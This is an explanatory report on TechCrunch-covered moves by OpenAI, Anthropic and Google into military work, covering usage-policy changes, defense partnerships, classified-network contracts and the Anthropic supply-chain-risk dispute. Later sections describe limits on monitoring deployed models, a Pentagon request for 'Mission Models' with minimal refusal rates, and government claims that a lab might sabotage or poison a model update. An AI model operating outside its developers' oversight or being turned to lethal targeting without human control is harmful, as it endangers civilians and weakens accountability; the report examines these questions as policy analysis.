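# TechCrunch's reporting on AI labs' turn toward military and defense work

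## TechCrunch, the Pentagon and the labs' early limits on military work

Between January 2024 and February 2025, three leading American developers of artificial intelligence moved toward military work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Google, the maker of Gemini, loosened rules they had set for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also made agreements with defense contractors. TechCrunch, an American technology news site, covered the shift, which comes down to four stories:

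- 12 January 2024: OpenAI's ban on military use (TechCrunch's own article of that day went unread for this account, which relies on other sources)
- 7 November 2024: Anthropic, the data-analysis contractor Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, AWS
- 4 December 2024: OpenAI and the weapons maker Anduril
- 4 February 2025: Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

### TechCrunch

Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in 2005. AOL bought it in 2010, Verizon later acquired it along with AOL, and the private equity firm Apollo bought it in 2021 with the other businesses that became today's Yahoo. The investment firm Regent now owns it. Axios reported that sale in *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025), about six weeks after the last of the four dates, so Yahoo owned the site throughout the period. Axios also noted that TechCrunch closed its subscription service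 and laid off a handful of staff in 2024.

A piece in the trade publication Marketing-Interactive, also titled *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent*, said the site provides breaking news and analysis for tech companies, startups and entrepreneurs. To someone who runs or funds a startup, the Pentagon is a very large customer, and a lab's deal with a defense contractor is primarily business news and secondarily arms policy. Kyle Wiggers covered Anthropic's deal for TechCrunch, and Maxwell Zeff Google's change of principles.

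### Project Maven and the 2018 protest

Defense money built much of early Silicon Valley. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*, the estrangement began in the 1990s, when the Pentagon warned its contractors of deep cuts and the next generation of technology firms pursued consumers instead. The Iraq war and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of government spying deepened the estrangement.

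Project Maven led to a dispute within Google over military work. The Pentagon launched the program in 2017 to analyze drone and satellite footage with AI. Military leaders credit it with greatly reducing the time needed to identify and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Google was an early contractor. In the spring of 2018, several thousand of its employees signed a letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work and promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and within days Pichai published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons.

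The employees had asked for more than this pledge, and Google's principles still let the company work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. But the pledge gave the industry a model, and over the next few years publishing a limit on military work became one way for an AI company to show that it was responsible. OpenAI's usage policy, which set the rules for what customers could do with its models, went further than Google's principles by banning all military use. Such limits probably lost the companies little business at the time, since language models were not yet good enough for the Pentagon to want many of them.

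When Apple declined to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone for the FBI, Washington took it as evidence that Silicon Valley was "morally unserious", in the words of Christian Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Brose is now chief strategy officer at Anduril, which sells to the military, so he has a commercial interest in the issue. The market for military AI has grown. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked by the Defense Department for nine AI firms in a single fiscal year. The same firms' spending on defense lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade.

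The protest changed who worked on Maven, but it is much harder to argue that it changed what the Pentagon went on to do. The project continued without Google. Palantir supplies its current form, the Maven Smart System, and in March 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it was in use across the department.

### Where a limit can sit

A lab can put a limit on military work in a public statement of principles, in its usage policy or in a contract with a particular customer. News stories tend to call all three the company's "rules", which obscures large differences in who can change them and who would notice a change.

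Principles are the easiest kind of limit to see and to drop. The company's leaders write them and can change them at any time without asking anyone. Anybody can read them, and reporters can compare old and new versions because web archives keep copies. But the public can't see whether the company follows them. No customer has agreed to them, and an outsider who thinks the company has broken them can usually only complain.

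A usage policy has more force, because customers accept it as a condition of service and the lab can cut off those who break it. The lab still controls the wording alone. The policy is also normally public, but a lab can privately grant a customer an exception. The published rule then no longer describes the terms for that customer, who may be the one readers care about most.

A limit written into a contract is the hardest for a lab to abandon quietly, because neither side can change the contract without the other. It is also the hardest to check, because the public may learn the supplier and the price, but the clauses on permitted use generally come out only through a leak, a lawsuit or a public dispute. The Brennan Center found that even basic facts about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting, and whether they work, often stay hidden from Congress.

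Because a contract needs two signatures, it can protect a limit only while the customer is willing to agree to it. In early 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy of requiring "all lawful purposes" terms, which let the government use a model for anything the law allows. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that Anthropic refused to remove two of its safeguards and the Pentagon retaliated. President Trump then pressed the same point across all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.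 A lab can still change the wording on its own web page, but these terms are meant to stop it from enforcing that wording by switching off a model that a military customer depends on.

### "No weapons" and "no military use"

The wording of a limit matters as much as its place, and is easiest to test against the steps of an actual attack, which armed forces call the kill chain. A 2023 white paper by the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, quoted by the technology site Futurism, lists six steps: find (detect something), fix (establish where it is), track (follow it), target (decide what to use against it and obtain approval), engage (attack) and assess (check the result). Of these, only the fifth step, engage, consists of using a weapon.

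Suppose a drone watches a compound for a week and its crew files sixty short reports. A targeting officer, whose job is to propose targets to a commander, gives all sixty to a language model and asks for a one-page summary. According to the summary, a grey truck arrived on four nights, and each time men unloaded long crates. The officer checks this against other intelligence and proposes the compound as a target. A military lawyer reviews the proposal, the commander approves it, and an aircraft destroys the building.

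If the lab's usage policy forbids military use, the officer broke it by submitting the reports, regardless of what happened to the compound afterward. If the policy forbids only weapons, the officer has a good case that they did nothing wrong. The model neither guided the bomb nor chose the target, and an insurance adjuster could use the same function on sixty damage reports. Google made a similar defense of its part in Maven in 2018, describing the software as flagging images for people to review.

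Its employees were not persuaded, and their objection has some merit, because the summary contributed to the strike. If the model left out the one report that mentioned children in the yard, the officer may never have known to look for them. Commanders should verify such output independently, but the Brennan Center warns that in practice they may defer to it. A broader rule can also cover technology that directly facilitates injury, as Google's 2018 pledge did, but the dispute then becomes what counts as "directly."

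A ban on military use and a ban on weapons overlap only in part. A navy cook who asks a model to scale up a soup recipe breaks the first but harms nobody, and a civilian gunmaker who asks for help with a new rifle breaks the second with no army involved. For a lab that sells to the Pentagon, replacing the military ban with the weapons ban in practice allows work on most of the kill chain, including nearly all the reading, sorting and comparing that language models do well.

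The Pentagon wants to use generative AI for military planning. Radha Plumb, then its chief digital and AI officer, told TechCrunch that the department was finding ways to "speed up the execution of kill chain". Her example was using generative AI to play through scenarios and weigh responses. Futurism treated this as a boast about killing faster. That is a harsh reading of a remark about planning, but it does show how closely planning is connected to the strike itself.

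### Secret data and IL6

Real drone reports are often classified, so an officer can't paste them into a public chatbot. The model has to run on computers the Defense Department trusts with the data. Impact Level 6 (IL6) is the department's accreditation for cloud systems holding data classified up to "secret", the middle of the three main US classification levels. IL5, the level below, covers sensitive but unclassified material, and top secret data needs separate arrangements.

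IL6 covers a system's security, meaning who can access it, where its data is stored and how well its network is separated from the public internet. It does not limit what an officer may ask a model to do, but it does affect how well a lab can enforce its own usage policy. A lab can check the traffic on its public service for forbidden uses, but on a closed government network it may have to rely on the customer, or the contractor that runs the system, for any information about how the model is used.

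### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon has its own rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. It first issued these rules in 2012 as Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) was the version in force when TechCrunch published all four stories.

The central requirement of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is that designers build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban these weapons, although news reports have often presented it as a ban. The government has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, so that its meaning can vary with the weapon and the setting. A commander can meet the requirement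 without directly controlling the weapon, by deciding when, where and why to use one that then picks its own targets.

The distinction depends on who selects the target. If an operator chooses a particular formation of enemy tanks for a missile to home in on, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator specifies only a model of tank and leaves the weapon to find some, it is autonomous, and in most cases three senior officials must approve it before formal development and three again before it enters service. They must verify, among other things, that the weapon will break off or request instructions if it can't stay within the intended time and area, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

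Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. A counter-drone system (equipment and software that detect, assess and stop hostile drones) can qualify for this exemption.

For the AI labs, the most important clause limits the directive to weapon systems. On an ordinary reading, that leaves out the model that summarized sixty drone reports for the targeting officer. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities by name. A lab that cites Pentagon policy as the safeguard on its models is therefore relying on rules that mostly don't cover what the models do. Plumb's assurance to TechCrunch that "we'll always have humans involved in the decision to employ force" also went further than the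 directive, which does not rule out weapons that make the final selection themselves.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *Defining Autonomy* that a software-driven kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions of autonomous weapons, but agrees that people use the term to mean different things.

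Trump's June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and ordered annual reviews. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the compressed schedule and asked what the department was doing to prevent unintended harm to American and allied personnel. By law, the defense secretary must notify the defense committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons for it, a requirement that does not apply to labs when they change their usage policies.

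## OpenAI removes its military ban and joins Anduril

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned military work. The new version kept a rule against harm but no longer mentioned the military.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | No using the service to harm yourself or others |
| Weapons | "Weapons development" banned | "Develop or use weapons" listed as an example of harm |
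| Armed forces | "Military and warfare" banned | No specific rule |

The new text was slightly stricter about weapons, since it covered use as well as development. OpenAI did not announce that it was deleting the military ban, a change it made in a larger rewrite meant to make the page "clearer" and "more readable". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* made the deletion public.

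TechCrunch published "OpenAI changes policy to allow military applications" on 12 January 2024. This account was written without reading the article, so it does not describe the article's text or how it treats the ethics.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use. In a later email, Felix added that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more convincing, because the ban on "military and warfare" uses was already clear but conflicted with a DARPA project. At Davos the following week, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, also mentioned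 talks with the government about tools to reduce veteran suicides, Semafor reported, and said the weapons ban would stay.

Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She objected that the new policy emphasized legality over safety. A language model that invents facts can get civilians killed even in a lawful operation. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, pointed to the use of AI targeting systems in Gaza and questioned how OpenAI would enforce such vague wording.

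Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies technology and war, predicted that OpenAI would support military operations as long as the work did not count as weapons development "narrowly defined". She thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems around it. Her objection applies to the officer's use of a model to summarize sixty drone reports. OpenAI had reason to make some change, since the old ban also blocked purely defensive cybersecurity, but it could have written an exception for that.

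### Microsoft's sales during the ban

Even under the old ban, the military could get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which resold them on its Azure cloud service. In June 2023, seven months before OpenAI deleted the ban, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that Azure's government customers could now use GPT-4 and GPT-3. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, which collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models. Microsoft suggested uses such as summarizing field reports.

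That October a Microsoft employee went further at a Pentagon training seminar hosted by the Space Force. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) reports that the slides proposed using OpenAI's image generator to make images to train battle management systems, which commanders use to follow a fight and coordinate strikes. Microsoft said it had not begun any such work. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch, although it gave its own presentation at the seminar.

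In March 2026 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had tested OpenAI's models through Azure in 2023. These details come from Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*, as Wired's article was not read for this report. Microsoft confirmed that the service became available to the government in 2023 under Microsoft's terms, but did not say when the Pentagon got access.

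"Workaround" makes this sound more secretive than it was, since Bloomberg had named a Pentagon office in print at the time. None of these reports shows a model being used in combat, either. But Microsoft held that its own usage policies governed such sales. If so, OpenAI's ban applied only to OpenAI's direct customers, and the Pentagon could get the same models from a reseller without breaking a rule it had accepted. Removing the ban therefore did more to let OpenAI sell directly to the military than to give the military access to the technology. The military could also still buy through Azure. Later in 2024, The Intercept (2024) found that US Africa Command had sought Microsoft cloud services that included OpenAI software, in a purchase worth less than $15 million.

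### The Anduril partnership

On 4 December 2024 OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on counter-drone systems. They aimed to improve how these systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to Anduril's release, which ASDNews reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*. The companies would explore using OpenAI's models to pull together urgent data, reduce operators' workload and help them better understand what was happening. They would train the models on Anduril's library of data about drone threats and operations.

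Suppose a base's sensors detect forty objects. Most are birds, a few are friendly aircraft, and two are drones carrying explosives. A model could save the people in the barracks by listing those two first on the operator's screen, but it could get a friendly helicopter's crew killed if it ranks the helicopter beside the drones when the operator has only seconds to decide. The operator may still choose whether to fire, but the model has shaped that decision far more directly than a summary written days before a strike.

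The deal also seemed to conflict with OpenAI's usage policy. In April 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson had told The Intercept that the company's policies prohibited using its tools to "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property". Counter-drone systems often destroy drones, which are property. According to NextGen Defense, OpenAI said the partnership complied with its policies because it focused on defending against unmanned aerial threats. There is a good moral argument for treating such defense differently. A drone attack in Jordan had killed three American soldiers in January 2024, and shooting down an unmanned aircraft usually kills nobody. But the policy wording OpenAI had given the press included no exception for defense.

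The companies called their commitment to AI safety and ethics "a cornerstone" of the partnership. They promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols", but did not say who would provide the oversight, what the protocols required or which uses they ruled out. The release did not include a price.

OpenAI employees raised much the same problem on internal forums that day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by the Washington Post, reports that some asked how OpenAI would stop its technology from being used against aircraft with people aboard. The question was fair, because the release listed "legacy manned platforms" among the threats facing American forces. One employee accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, though some staff supported the deal. Executives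 replied that the work was purely defensive and that democratic governments needed the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

None of the sources used here show how TechCrunch covered the partnership, and the site's own page on it was not read. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* consisted mostly of statements from the two companies' chief executives, with brief mentions of OpenAI's nonprofit origins and protests at Google.

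OpenAI later made a similarly narrow distinction about attack drones. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (February 2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two companies competing to build voice-controlled drone swarms for the Pentagon. Unnamed people familiar with the plan said OpenAI's technology would only turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions and would have no role in targeting or flying the drones. Suchman had described almost exactly this kind of arrangement two years earlier.

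### The 2025 prototype contracts

By then OpenAI was also selling directly to the Pentagon. In June 2025 it announced a pilot with the department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which on 14 July presented it as one of four awards (CDAO, 2025). The others went to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, though the government may pay far less. The labs were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out multi-step tasks. Albon (2025) noted in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon did not specify the missions.

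In September 2026, after a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, Sam Biddle described over 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The prototypes were meant to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in areas from logistics to "warfighting". All four labs agreed to refine their models for problems in intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

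The contracts also made the labs advisers to their customer. The Pentagon could brief them on missions, threats and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would comment on its strategy, join simulated crises and forecast the risks of coming models. Khlaaf, by then chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, saw a conflict of interest in letting companies judge the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon argued that frontier labs know best what is coming next. Both points can be true, and an independent assessor could check the labs' forecasts without excluding them.

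### The classified-network agreement

On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks. The next day it published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three "red lines": no use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI claimed the deal had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

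The published clauses are weaker than the red lines. They first allow the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not always require it, so the clause does not clearly keep OpenAI's models out of a weapon that meets the directive's requirements without human control. The clause comes even less close to prohibiting the models from helping a person choose a target.

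Critics also asked what would happen if the government changed its rules. OpenAI replied that later changes could not loosen the contract's limits because it refers to the surveillance and weapons laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing gives a date for Directive 3000.09, but the sentence restricting autonomous weapons refers to policy without a date. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, that nothing OpenAI had released would stop those policies from changing. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security, said the company had intended the contract to refer to the law as it stood at signing. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post on the dispute, responds that contract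 law does not usually work that way. The question became more pressing in June, when Trump ordered a revision of the directive.

OpenAI's better defense is technical. It runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses), and has security-cleared staff involved. It also supplies the models only through the cloud, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access would make it hard to use the models in a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio, but it is less obvious why a drone with a good connection couldn't take instructions from a model in a data center.

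### The surveillance clauses

The first version of the agreement barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This left an obvious gap, because American agencies can legally buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers and use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze such data at scale, Mulligan said the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) cited a declassified government report describing such purchases. Senator Ron Wyden, who has investigated them, said the Pentagon had been buying and analyzing Americans' data for years.

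OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the text on 2 March. The new wording prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic spying on Americans. The Pentagon also accepted that this prohibits "deliberate" tracking or monitoring with purchased data. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

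This was a real improvement, but its effect depends heavily on how "intentionally" and "deliberate" are interpreted. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) gives the example of a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users, whose location data US Special Operations Command bought in bulk. If only 1% of the users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them. The government has also long held that "surveillance" means collecting data, not searching data it already has. Under that interpretation, an analyst could ask a model to profile Americans from an existing database. The amendment's mention of the "use" of purchased data suggests otherwise, but OpenAI has published no definitions that would settle the question.

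It is also unclear how much the exclusion of intelligence agencies covers. Laperruque asked whether another part of the Pentagon could run a task on the NSA's behalf. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had a separate $3.5 million contract with OpenAI when the company made its March statement. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to run Cyber Command and the NSA at the same time.

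Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, told The Intercept that he doubted the contract contained the intelligence exclusion. Carson was not a neutral observer, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, said only publishing the contract could settle the question. Mulligan wrote that she was not "obligated to share contract language". TechRadar reported that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown conceded the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered" but said the update addressed them. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned over the agreement.

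### Who can enforce the limits

OpenAI says it keeps "full control" over its safety stack and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. But Altman told staff in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept. Trump's June memorandum is also meant to stop suppliers from making material changes without the government's approval. An update to a classifier that blocks a whole type of military request might well count as one.

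The February contract papers include one part of OpenAI's plan, which is to have its engineers work inside the military. The Intercept found that they can be sent to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Their presence could help OpenAI notice misuse, although the papers describe their job as helping government staff set up and use the system. A section headed "System Oversight" might give more detail, but the government redacted all of it. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section.

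The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes another document from the lawsuit that relates to the safety stack. Under this version of the contract, labeled P00003, OpenAI would test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the language and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon also denied that any active contract with OpenAI included the phrase.

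The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, had reasons to doubt this. It had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document showed that both sides had signed an expanded P00003 on 6 February. A government lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said the document was not final. OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the language, but the evidence that OpenAI accepted it is much weaker.

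OpenAI could sell a model with a low refusal rate without abandoning its red lines. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for drone strikes, and a model sold to help targeting officers would have to refuse less. Whether OpenAI had kept its red lines would depend on which requests the model still refused. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

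## Anthropic sells Claude to defense agencies through Palantir and AWS

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude in a system accredited for secret data. Three companies supplied the parts:

- Anthropic: the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models
- Palantir: its AI Platform, a data-analysis product, running in an environment with IL6 accreditation
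- AWS: the cloud underneath, including SageMaker, a managed service for running AI models

Palantir and AWS already had the accreditation, which few companies hold. Putting Claude inside Palantir's environment let Anthropic reach secret data without first getting its own system accredited. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that firms with government contracting experience had a head start in this market. It also noted that Scale AI was offering the Pentagon Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model.

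Analysts were to use Claude to process large amounts of data, find patterns, review documents and help officials decide in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared this with an insurer that had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. The comparison works for the reading and sorting, but a mistaken air strike can't be corrected afterward the way an insurance policy can.

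The companies did not give a price or name any forbidden uses. TechCrunch's article on the deal was not read for this report, and the sources used do not show how the site covered the dispute that followed.

### The exceptions for government

Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* had described contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it.

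Anthropic kept all its other restrictions and named four of them, which covered disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. It did not name domestic surveillance, although the exception covered only foreign intelligence. The exceptions also applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower tier in Anthropic's system for ranking how dangerous a model could be.

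Under these terms, the targeting officer could probably have Claude summarize sixty drone reports, because summarizing reports about a foreign compound is intelligence analysis. Asking Claude which building to hit comes much closer to the use of weapons. Anthropic's examples were all about preventing harm, so readers had little reason to think the same permission could help with a strike. A court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) says the Pentagon began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" that same year.

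By January 2026, the policy's terms for the Pentagon had loosened to also permit offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Anthropic may not have considered a lawful American cyberattack "malicious", but few readers of the 2024 statement would have guessed that the policy allowed one.

### Rules on a network Anthropic can't see

The Palantir deal put Claude on a closed network, where a lab struggles to enforce its usage policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes Anthropic's limited control there, using facts that came from the company and that the government did not dispute. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its policy there. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a monitor that scores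 prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

The policy is still a contract, which customers may honor. Training also gives Anthropic some influence, since its effects stay with the model wherever customers run it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a fix. But refusals are a crude way to enforce a policy on military use, because Claude could not tell from the sixty reports whether the officer was planning a strike or a hostage rescue.

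Anthropic defends selling anyway on the grounds that its customer is a democracy. In July 2025, when it won one of the Pentagon's four prototype contracts, Anthropic wrote that democracies must maintain "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". OpenAI's executives had defended the Anduril deal similarly. The argument has some force against foreign rivals, but it is weaker when an elected government wants to use the technology against its own citizens. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed that problem in a January 2026 essay calling for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies". By then the company was arguing with the Pentagon over the same issue.

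### The two limits Anthropic kept

Claude had become important to the military by late 2025. Anthropic held a top secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it was a mistake for the department to have been "solely reliant on one model". Law enforcement agencies had already felt stifled by the company's limits on surveillance, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America*, which cited Semafor.

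That fall Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses", its wording at the time for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare". These two were much narrower than the 2024 rule against designing or using weapons. On an ordinary reading, they would let an officer ask Claude to help choose a target, as long as a person made the decision to attack.

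Amodei gave Michael a different reason for each limit. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause, though better models could eventually remove that objection. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that a more capable Claude would make this problem worse. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

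The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what it may do and that a company should not add its own limits. As an example, Michael testified that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to one of the company's red lines. If his account is accurate, this was a poor arrangement for anyone with only minutes to respond to an attack. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

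### The designation

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security and whose use in defense work is restricted. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats Claude as a danger to the military and the second treats it as so essential that the government must commandeer it.

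Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on X. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", a ban that would have covered contractors' civilian work too.

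OpenAI made its own agreement for classified networks within hours. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the safety layer in that deal "safety theater". The government later cited the memo in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although the press published it only after Hegseth had signed the formal designation.

The Next Web and Newsweek reported that Palantir's Maven system ran Claude and helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. Claude's part is disputed. Press reports partly blamed over-reliance on AI for a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

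Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. In a four-page memo giving the reasons, Michael called Anthropic a "hostile party" that might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained about its behavior in the press. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here." That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

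Anthropic sued on 9 March. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the measures, and it estimated that the measures combined would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her court, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during a war.

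Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue, Section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage" or otherwise "subvert" a national security system. Michael had first told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and Michael stopped making that claim within a week. The government then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new model before using it, and that nobody had explained why those tests would miss a poisoned one.

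Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She gave heavy weight to the timing, because Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced its conclusion, and the record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from the preceding years. She also held that the law gave Hegseth no power to forbid contractors' unrelated business with the company. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded presidential authority, and she left the Pentagon free to buy from someone else.

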